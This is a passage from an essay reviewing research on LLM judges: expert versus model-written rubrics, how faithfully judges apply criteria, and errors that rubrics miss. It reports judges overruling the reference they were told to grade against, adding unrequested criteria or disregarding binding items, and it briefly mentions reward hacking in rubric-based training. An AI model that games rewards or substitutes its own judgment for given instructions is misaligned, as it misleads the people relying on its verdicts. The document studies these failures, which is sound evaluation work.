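| Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

It mattered little who wrote the reference when GPT-4o could answer the question itself. When it couldn't, its own reference was useless or harmful, because GPT-4o was comparing the answers with its own mistake. Using the human reference largely fixed this. The graders had seen the human references too, which may inflate their agreement with GPT-4o, but less than in the proof experiment, since these questions have definite answers.

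The human references seem to have helped mostly because they were correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested all five judges with different references on the questions that graders confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa averaged 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's correct answers and 0.69 with the human references, though the margins of error for the last two overlap. Kappa fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. A false reference can therefore be worse than none, and false elements in guidance may do similar harm.

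Krumdick and colleagues conclude that an expert can check a model's reference answer instead of writing one. This is reasonable for questions that the model can answer, and their comparison included only those. For other questions, the expert has to correct the model's draft or start again. The expert also has to check carefully. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

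Checking a list of required elements is probably harder than checking a solution. An accountant can check a solution by recalculating the lease expense, but someone reviewing a model's list has the same trouble noticing missing items as DEER's reviewers do.

### Borrowing from experts' lists

Models can also adapt criteria that experts wrote for other tasks. *RubricRAG* tests this on HealthBench, where physicians wrote a rubric for each medical conversation. For a new question, the system finds the 20 most similar questions in its collection and gives their rubrics to the model Qwen3-14B, which writes a new one. A smaller Qwen model then scores a response to each of 300 questions twice, once with the new rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when Qwen3-14B was given no example rubrics, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with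 examples from similar questions.

One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. The rubric that the model wrote unaided required an urgent transfer and a list of warning signs. When the model was given similar examples, its rubric also required preparations for transport and care while waiting. The physicians included two points missing from both generated rubrics. They wanted advice to raise the hips and not push the cord back if the umbilical cord prolapsed, and they penalised recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

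The unaided rubric for this question also assigns negative points to good behaviour in five of its ten criteria, such as −4 for not downplaying the urgency, so a careful answer would lose marks. This error may be common, because responses scored slightly below zero on average with the unaided rubrics and 0.37 with the physicians'. Random examples raised the average to 0.40. Part of the improvement over the unaided rubrics may therefore come from learning the format, and the difference between random and similar examples (0.47 to 0.55) is a better estimate of what the physicians' knowledge added.

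With similar examples, the model still missed about 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%. Its rubrics also became more repetitive. One counted the same point twice by rewarding advice to transfer the woman and separately penalising the lack of it. The models in this study are small, and a stronger one might write better rubrics from the same examples.

### Writing the principles once

*JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for reusing expertise. Its tasks are reports on strategic sourcing, for example on certified suppliers of steel tumblers with cheap shipping. Experts wrote 17 evaluation "skills", each with a template of points to check on a subject such as regulatory compliance. For each query, the system selects the relevant skills, about five on average, and a model turns them into a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

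A second step looks for factual errors in the particular report, which experts can't foresee when they write guidance. A model lists the report's factual claims and checks them on the web. Any conclusion that depends on a false claim gets no credit. One report converted a price range from Canadian to US dollars at the wrong rate, so its argument about pricing scored zero.

Five experts rated 180 reports, and Lin and colleagues compared their ratings with those of GPT-5 under different conditions.

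| What the judge used | Pearson's r with experts | Spearman's ρ with experts |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 0.667 | 0.736 |
| Model-written checklist | 0.769 | 0.758 |
| Checklist based on expert skills | 0.844 | 0.800 |
| Expert skills and checks of the report's claims | 0.858 | 0.862 |

The second and third rows come closest to a comparison of a model's criteria with an expert's for long professional reports. The model-written checklist alone accounted for just over half of the total improvement in Pearson's r, and the expert skills accounted for most of the rest. The expert skills added more to Spearman's ρ than the checklist did. Expert input improved both measures, even though no expert wrote a list for any individual report.

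The skills also took little work, less than 15 person-days for 150 queries, and they can be reused for new queries. By comparison, HealthBench needed 262 physicians and 11 months.

The method did much worse in medicine. GPT-5 summarised HealthBench's criteria into general skills, and the system used them to write its own checklists. Scores from these checklists had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with scores from the physicians' checklists, compared with 0.15 without skills. The correlation rose to 0.53 after Lin and colleagues removed about a fifth of the cases as outliers, though dropping outliers usually raises a correlation. They say the checklists for the removed cases contain very specific clinical details, such as exact doses.

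Such details are the main reason to have a specialist write a list for each task. A general principle like "gives safe dosing advice" doesn't help a judge that lacks the correct dose. Lin and colleagues accept that their approach may work less well in fields like medicine that depend on detailed knowledge. Sourcing reports need sound business principles, but the chloramine report depends on a few specific facts about chemistry and pipes.

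### Making models recall what they know

A model may know such facts and still not use them. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The study repeated this at 11 randomness settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

One text was a pitch to investors for a company offering private tutoring to schoolchildren in China. All three judges gave it more than 9 out of 10, praising its format and confident projections. None mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before producing a rubric and scoring the text. This time the judges mentioned the ban. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 to 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9 and praised the pitch for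 turning policy constraints into an advantage.

This is a good argument for model-written guidance, because the judges' own notes included the ban, as a specialist's list would have, without taking any expert time. But such guidance only works for facts that the model knows and connects with the task.

The statistical evidence from this study is harder to interpret. With knowledge-based rubrics, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by another. Song and colleagues argue that the judges had agreed because they all favored polished writing, and that the new rubrics made them assess substance. But each judge was now using a different rubric, which would lower agreement even if the rubrics were no better. In a separate test, giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, more than doubled their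 agreement.

Song and colleagues reply that noise would have lowered agreement in every domain, but agreement rose by 0.27 on academic tasks and 0.22 on education, and fell by 0.06 on literature. The changes for finance and politics reportedly lay between these values, which is difficult to reconcile with the large overall decrease. The study also has no human ratings, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether the new scores were more accurate.

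### Clearer criteria without human input

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a separate study from DEER, did compare judges with people, and it used much newer models. It tested whether a model can improve an existing rubric using only the judges' disagreements. Five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, first applied each part of a rubric to sample texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts that had caused the most disagreement, sometimes adding examples. In a control condition, it rewrote the same number of other parts.

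On SummEval, a set of expert-rated news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65. Their agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the other parts barely affected agreement among the judges, but agreement with the experts was slightly higher (0.516 against 0.494).

Han and Kim explain that an unclear criterion can be read in several ways, and a model that sees only judges' verdicts has no way to identify the reading the experts intended. Its guidance may state a different reading so clearly that all the judges follow it. For example, judges might disagree on whether a report "adequately covers health effects". The model's guidance could end the disagreement by requiring a paragraph on trihalomethanes, when the water engineer had meant lead.

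The procedure had no reliable effect on two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of conversations. On HealthBench, Han and Kim rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the cases, so a large overall effect was unlikely. Their study shows that model-written clarifications can make judges more consistent without making them more accurate, but it doesn't test new guidance that a model writes from its own knowledge. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria and then asking people what those criteria should mean, which would take little of an expert's time.

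### Do stronger judges need experts less?

A stronger judge knows more, so it should need fewer facts from a specialist. The finance experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.14 on questions it could answer and by 0.53 on those it couldn't. If these gains stayed the same, a judge that could answer 70% of the questions would gain about

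0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.26

on average, and one that could answer 95% would gain 0.16. (Kappas don't average exactly, so this is only an approximation.)

A newer study, *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, found almost no gain from giving judges an expert's reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 judged responses to 48 tasks that people had also scored. A prompt with the reference did as well as a plain prompt or slightly better, and a prompt that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse than both. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The judges may also have known enough about language teaching to do without the reference.

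In RubricBench, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini scored 26.7 points higher with human rubrics than with its own, and the much stronger GPT-5.1 scored 28.3 points higher. The difference for Gemini-3-Pro was 22.1 points. In Sun and colleagues' later tests, GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own, so a stronger model still gained nothing from writing its own criteria.

These results are compatible if judges gain knowledge faster than they learn what people consider important. A current model probably knows that chloramine can release lead from old pipes, but it may not treat a missing paragraph on lead as a serious fault unless a list requires one. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models learn such priorities more easily from human choices than from more computation.

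Weak judges can't always use expert standards. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) learned rubrics from examples of expert human writing and gave them to four judges. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, was the only one to rate a model's stories and encyclopedia articles above the human ones. On RubricBench, GPT-4o-mini reached only 73% with the human rubrics, while the other six judges reached 82% to 85%.

Stronger models can provide some of the help a weak judge needs. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), reference answers from leading models raised agreement among 11 open models from 76.6% to 81.4%. Using five references instead of one raised the judges' average accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%. The strongest judges can't be helped this way, because there is no better model to write references for them.

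The models under evaluation are improving too. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines methods that use a small number of correct labels to remove bias from a large number of LLM verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge still needs at least 500 with one. The theorem is about verdicts, not guidance, but it implies that better judges won't necessarily make experts redundant if the models being judged are equally good.

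Han and Kim's judges are recent enough to test the effect of judge strength, but their experiment compared rubrics with a model's revisions of them, and no expert wrote a competing version. A more direct test would give DEER's judge prompt to a current model twice, once with the specialist's list and once with a list the model wrote after recalling facts about the subject. If the model found the same faults in the reports with both lists, experts could check lists instead of writing them.

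## How faithfully judges apply written guidance

A good list of criteria only helps if the judge applies it. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis but failed to apply it. To measure such execution errors, researchers have a judge and several experts mark the same answer against the same criteria, then compare their verdicts on each criterion. Because everyone uses the same list, flaws in it matter less than when researchers compare overall scores.

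### Item-by-item agreement

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance, provides one of the cleanest checks of how faithfully judges apply written criteria. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for each question. For 101 questions, two experts and three LLM judges marked every criterion for two answers, one by GPT-5 and one by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

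| Grader | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Akyürek and colleagues' comparison is fairer than DEER's because they compared both judges and experts with one expert at a time. Two of the judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. The team chose o4-mini for the benchmark because it cost less.

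Agreement at this level still leaves room for many errors. Suppose every grader marks about half of the criteria as met. A kappa of 0.6 then means agreement on 80% of them. On the 20% where the two experts disagree, the judge has to side with one and contradict the other, so these items add 10 points to its average disagreement with an expert. That average is 20%, so the other 10 points must come from items where the experts agree and the judge contradicts both:

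0.20 = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.10

The judge contradicts the experts on one in eight of the items they agree on. A third expert with the same kappa would contradict the other two just as often. But an evaluation may use one judge for thousands of answers. If that judge misreads a criterion the same way every time, its errors won't cancel out as those of many different experts might.

The results in medicine are a little less favourable. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. Their disagreement may therefore explain much of the judge's apparent error. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared several judges with the physicians on 52 of the original conversations. On a closely related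 measure, the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. This suggests a small real gap, though 52 conversations are too few to be sure.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a more careful design. Three chief physicians who did not help write the rubrics mark each criterion independently, and the judge has to match their majority. The study also scores each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. Using outsiders is sensible because they, like the judge, have only the wording of an item, whereas its writer knows what it was supposed to mean. The pass mark is less strict, since a judge passes if its macro F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which makes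 the second condition easier to meet with less data.

The best evidence on long reports comes from ResearchRubrics, in which Sharma and colleagues had nine annotators check the rubric items for 303 reports, for a total of nearly 7,800 verdicts. With yes-or-no marking, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against the annotators' verdicts. ResearchRubrics puts this 12 to 17 points or more below the best agreement between people. The judges did somewhat worse here than on PRBench, perhaps because a fact is harder to find in a long report than in a chat answer.

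### Stricter than the experts

Judges and experts can also read an item the same way but disagree about what satisfies it. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025) trained a model to write research plans, using the share of rubric items it satisfied as the reward. A language model had extracted the rubrics from published papers, with ten items for each research goal. Twenty-five machine learning experts then examined plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal, and judged 84% of the items to be at least necessary for a good plan.

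The experts and three judge models then marked each item for two plans per goal, one by the trained model and one by the original. The ranges below cover both sets of plans.

| Judge | Agreed when experts failed an item | Agreed when experts passed an item | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89–91% | 46–49% | 0.17–0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96–98% | 31–34% | 0.13–0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 95–98% | 22–29% | 0.10 |

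A judge that failed every item would score 100% in the second column, so the high figures there do not by themselves show that a judge is accurate. The published rates imply that, of every 100 items for the trained model's plans, the experts passed about 84 and failed about 16. GPT-5 failed 15 of those 16, but it also failed 59 of the 84 that the experts passed, so the experts agreed with only about one in five of its fail verdicts.

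The judges were stricter than the experts, largely because of their instructions. For each item, a judge had to say whether the relevant part of the plan violated any of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details, having no overlooked flaws and not costing more than necessary. A single violation meant that the item failed. The experts usually passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have followed the written rules more closely than the experts did.

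Despite their strictness, all three judges gave the trained model a higher score than the original one, as did the experts, who preferred its plans in 70% of comparisons. But the judges' scores are badly misleading as a measure of how many requirements a plan meets. DEER's judge could have a similar problem, because it must treat an element as missing if the report explains it less fully than the guidance requires.

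The judges also agreed with each other much more on some guidelines than on others. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything in the item, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it contained overlooked flaws or gave a well-justified rationale. If experts' lists work the same way, judges should apply an element such as "mentions lead pipes" more consistently than "justifies the claim that the switch is safe". Written guidance would then help more with omissions than with logical leaps.

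### Correct items, wrong decisions

On RubricBench, even the best judges chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs when they had the human-written rubric. Some of these pairs may have no clearly better answer. In others, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge had understood the rubric but not acted on it.

In one case, a user needed help with code that places planets at random in 3D space without putting them too close together. The rubric required a complete replacement for the planet-generating function, ready to paste into the program. Answer A contained the whole function, while Answer B contained only a patch to the distance check and a separate grid-based method. The judge wrote that B "fails complete, directly reusable version", then chose B because it diagnosed and explained the problem better. The judge had treated the requirement as an advantage that a good explanation could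 outweigh.

Zhang and colleagues describe three other patterns:

- The judge changes the weight of the items. One rubric required a real quarterback from the National Football League and the format of a screenplay. The judge noted that both answers failed the first requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five items.
- The judge adds a criterion. Two answers about drinking enough water met every item, so the judge preferred the one that it thought fitted healthy habits better, which the rubric didn't mention.
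- The judge doesn't reject an answer that it should reject. For the request to convert every SQL query, the rubric called for working code with a limited scope. The judge chose an answer whose code compiled, although comments stood in for the actual conversion.

Some of these failures stem as much from the rubric as from the judge. If both answers meet every item and the judge has to choose one, it must use something outside the rubric. The quarterback rubric also gave no rule for two answers that both fail a requirement, and counting the remaining items is a natural way to decide. Of the four cases, the planet one is most clearly an error in applying the rubric. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred.

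They suggest marking which items are binding or giving the items explicit weights. In DEER, for example, one missing core element limits a coverage score to 6. But the judge applies that limit itself and could overlook it, as the other judge did with the planets. It would be safer to have the judge only mark each item and let a program calculate the score. In the planets case, the judge had correctly marked the requirement as unmet for answer B, so a program that treated it as binding would have chosen A.

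### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge may also resist a criterion because it contradicts what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 3,450 short factual questions from four datasets, replacing each correct reference answer with a false one. A model wrote two one-sentence answers to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one.

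The judge received a question, a reference and an answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct according to the reference. This should be easy even when the reference is false, since it only requires comparing two short texts. One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference and the answer both named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and marked the answer incorrect.

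The table shows how often, in percent, three of the 13 judges gave the right verdict on questions from the NQ-Open dataset. The false references here were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| True | False | Incorrect | 98.5 | 88.1 | 97.1 |
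| False | True | Incorrect | 91.7 | 64.6 | 92.6 |
| False | Same as reference | Correct | 26.8 | 74.9 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o rejected almost all of the true answers in the third row, so it wasn't simply ignoring the false references. It also rejected most answers that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B made a different mistake more often, accepting about a third of the true answers even though they contradicted the reference.

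Across the four datasets, random false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 points. More plausible false references, such as a different famous goalkeeper, lowered it by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in every test. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably better, which holds within some model families. Training a model to reason seems to matter more. With random false references, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 13 to 49 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 2 to 14.

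To test whether the conflict caused these errors, Lee and colleagues also tried swapped references that agreed with the judge. They asked each judge the questions without a reference, picked those where its answer differed from the dataset's, and used its answer as the swapped reference. The judges graded about equally well with either reference, so they could follow a swapped reference when it matched their own answer.

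The strength of the judge's prior knowledge also mattered. Accuracy fell further when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and further on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be confident about.

### From short answers to reports

These results suggest that a judge will probably follow a specialist's list where it has no view of its own, but may follow it least where it has a firm but mistaken view. That would be a problem for expert guidance, because a list is most useful where it supplies something the judge lacks or has wrong. For example, a judge that has learned the common advice that tap water is safe for fish after standing overnight might accept a report that repeats it, even though an element in the list says that chloramine stays in the water.

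The same resistance can protect a good report from a mistaken element, such as the one on unbounded rewards. But an evaluator can't rely on this, because deliberately false references misled the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment.

The effect may not be as large with reports. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, and their references were false by design, often absurdly so. A specialist's corrections are usually true, and a capable model may recognise a true statement even if it would have answered differently. The control experiment offers some support for this. In it, the dataset's original reference differed from the judge's answer, but judges graded about as accurately with that reference as with their own answer. However, some of the differences were slight, such as GPT-4o's "secularism" and the dataset's "separationism".

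Many required elements also don't contradict anything the judge learned in training. An element that requires a discussion of lead pipes only specifies what the judge should look for. Conflict is more likely when an element states a surprising fact or requires something the judge would otherwise give little weight.

Longer answers could also make the problem worse, because they give the judge more chances to apply its own standards. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example with free-text answers. A model had to answer from a passage that said people can treat a toothache at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". The model answered that home treatment was possible and repeated the passage's tips. GPT-4o, whose task was to compare the answer with the reference, marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 such answers,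 GPT-4o's kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the graders themselves.

The same study suggests that stronger models may still have this problem. When GPT-5.2 had to answer questions using only a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's prior knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. That was the largest drop among the six models tested. Answering from a passage differs from judging, though, and GPT-5 did very well as a judge in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

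A direct test with reports would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a judge about each element before showing it the list, then check whether it marks reports less accurately on the elements where its answer differed from the list.

### Ways of presenting items

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost with random false references.

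| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several runs | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

A blunt instruction reduced the loss by 30% to 40%, while worked examples barely helped. Reasoning increased the loss on three of the four datasets, but reduced it on all four when the false references were plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to notice a conflict between its knowledge and the reference, but doesn't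 tell it which to follow. A prompt that contains expert guidance should therefore state what the judge must do when it disagrees with an element of that guidance.

Repeating the guidance may also help judges follow it. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that when models had to answer from a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, repeating the passage could make them follow it at least as well as adding an explanation did. They didn't test this with judges.

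Yes-or-no items seem easier to apply consistently than items with partial credit. In Sharma and colleagues' study, macro F1 between judges and annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was a third option, about 0.2 lower than with yes-or-no marking. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart, and the three research systems they tested ranked in the same order either way.

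But macro F1 naturally falls when there are more labels. If all labels were equally common, random marking would score 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. On that rough basis, the judges covered about 48% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement with two labels and 33% with three, so the real difference is smaller than it looks. Sharma and colleagues also produced the yes-or-no verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as not met. The higher score after this merging shows that some of the disagreement was between "partially" and "not", but it doesn't show that judges decide better when they have only two options.

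By contrast, DEER's judge agreed better with experts on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one. The two findings are compatible because a finer scale makes it harder to achieve the exact label matches that macro F1 requires, but it can record small differences between reports, which helps pairwise agreement.

Sending each item in a separate request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software does, would plausibly help, but the evidence is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues' reviewers found far more faulty reasoning when they read a paper one passage at a time, which suggests that smaller jobs help, but there the program divided the text, not the criteria. Separate requests would also stop a judge from trading one item against another, as in the planet case. But a judge that sees one item at a time can't notice that two items penalise the same gap. It would also have to read the whole report again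 for each item, unless the software can reuse its earlier processing of the report. A ResearchRubrics task has about 26 items, so for a report of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) the judge would read about 520,000 tokens.

Goel and colleagues found that smaller judges were too lenient, so they had the judge list a plan's weaknesses before marking the items. This made the judge stricter and brought its verdicts closer to Claude Sonnet 4's, but that may not be an improvement, since Claude Sonnet 4 failed about two-thirds of the items that experts had passed.

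The wording of a criterion also matters. Sharma and colleagues compared bare criteria with versions that included a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The examples raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points for yes-or-no marking. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, macro F1 fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to random marking. They think the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The annotators' verdicts presumably referred to the original wording, so even a judge that followed the new wording perfectly would have disagreed with them. An expert who has a model reword a list should therefore check that each criterion still requires the same thing.

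## Unlisted errors, disagreement among experts and ageing guidance

A judge can apply every item on a list of required content exactly as the specialist intended and still give a high score to a bad report, because a report can contain everything on the list and also a serious mistake.

### A full score with a dangerous mistake

Suppose a report on chloramine meets all three of the weighted statements, on standing water, lead pipes and trihalomethanes, and scores 6/6. It also contains this sentence: "Dialysis clinics need no new equipment, because their filters already remove chlorine." Filters that remove chlorine may let chloramine through, and chloramine in dialysis water destroys patients' red blood cells. A water engineer would reject the report, but its score stays at 6/6 because none of the statements mentions dialysis.

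The specialist could add a negative item, such as the penalty in Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. But nobody can foresee every error, and there are many more ways to be wrong about chloramine than there are facts to require. Existing rubrics reflect this and give little weight to checking whether content is true. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a model classify 12,956 items from RubricHub, a set of automatically generated rubrics. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the judge to check truth carried 3.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 7.8%.

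Rubric items that deduct points can also make an LLM judge's rankings worse. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-written legal rubrics with deductions for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 applied them, the deductions offset the extra points that better answers had earned, and it ranked the answers much better without the deductions. Better answers in this study were usually longer, so the judge may have found more to penalise in them. Removing the deductions made little difference to lawyers' rankings.

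A general item such as "The report contains no seriously false statement" covers errors that nobody foresaw, but the judge has to recognise them unaided. Suppose the general item has weight 2 and the judge does as well as the one in Fox and colleagues' test, which caught 51.3% of flawed texts and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. The report with the dialysis error then scores 6/8 when the judge notices it and 8/8 when it doesn't, which averages

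1 − 0.513 × 0.25 ≈ 0.87

A sound report averages 0.975 because of the false alarms. An error that could kill someone therefore lowers the average score by only 0.10. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends deciding in advance which errors should make an answer fail whatever its other merits. This would make the penalty large enough, but wouldn't help the judge notice the error.

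### Checking claims against sources

Another approach is to check a report's factual claims separately from the rubric. In DEER, a program breaks the report into individual claims and sorts them into six types. It checks claims that have a citation, and uncited claims whose support appears elsewhere in the report. It skips claims that only structure the text, that nobody could verify, or that have no identifiable support. To find sources for an uncited claim, a model identifies the earlier sentences on which the claim depends, and the claim inherits their citations:

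V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

Here C(s) is the set of sources cited in sentence s, r₁ and r₂ are the earlier sentences, and V(s) is the set of sources to check. A model then reads those sources and decides whether they support the claim.

If the dialysis sentence follows one that cites a manufacturer's page on chlorine filters, it inherits that citation. The checker can then find that the page doesn't mention chloramine. But if the report cites a website that makes the same mistake, the claim passes. If the report has no relevant source anywhere, the checker skips the claim. The checker therefore tests whether a report's sources support its claims, not whether the claims are true.

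This difference affects DEER's scores. GPT-5 with reasoning but no web search scored 6.18 for analytical soundness and 2.11 for the integrity of its information. With web search, its score for soundness was nearly the same, at 6.08, but its score for integrity rose to 5.63. Searching may have made its claims more accurate, but much of the increase probably came from having sources to check.

The least reliable step is sorting the claims into types. Han and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini found over 90% of the claims, and that its verdicts on whether sources supported them reached an F1 of up to 0.92. But its F1 for sorting was at most 0.69, so the program probably skips some claims it could have checked.

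Lin and colleagues' system for sourcing reports searches the web for evidence instead, so it could catch the dialysis error even without a citation if it found a reliable page. Claim checking and expert guidance complement each other well, since a claim checker can't detect that a report never mentions lead. Neither helps much with a logical leap that the list doesn't cover, because every claim in a bad argument may be true.

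### When experts disagree

Specialists sometimes disagree about whether an answer is adequate. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36.

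Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% came from the details of each case and from noise. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so screening out unusual graders would barely reduce disagreement.

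Some of the noise may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but the dataset can't show how much because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medical question has no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no particular uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit an open question, but each imagines a different patient when information is missing. If the same is true of reports, the chloramine task should state whether the town has lead pipes. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better prompts would leave most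 of it in place.

### Two experts, two lists

HealthBench's physicians disagreed about how to apply criteria they were given. Experts may also disagree about which criteria belong on a list, but there is much less evidence about this. In PRBench, an independent expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria in the finished rubrics, but accepting a criterion is easier than thinking of it. Suppose two water engineers each write ten criteria, and six are the same. If each engineer finds the other's remaining four reasonable, a review like PRBench's would show 100% agreement, although the lists share only 6 of 14 distinct criteria.

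No published study seems to have measured this overlap directly. Comparing the independent drafts behind RubricBench's rubrics would be an easy way to start.

Experiments with models suggest that the choice of rubric can affect scores more than random variation in judging does. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently wrote three rubrics of about ten criteria each for every programming task. A judge scored each of 400 code changes five times with each rubric. The scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated runs with the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020), so an evaluator who only reran the judge would miss most of the uncertainty. On average, the three sets of rubrics distinguished better code from worse about equally well, so the choice matters less for a benchmark's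 overall result than for a single task.

The differences are larger when different models write the rubrics. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.59 when they used identical rubrics, but at only 0.22 to 0.25 when each judge wrote its own.

People also agree more when they share a list. Nagl cites a German mock exam on which graders' marks were spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one. But a scheme can produce this agreement by settling questions on which competent graders could reasonably differ. Nagl also describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed about answers because the grading rules did not cover a point. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. If someone with the minority view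 had written a list, judges using it might have followed that view just as uniformly.

### Good answers that the list doesn't foresee

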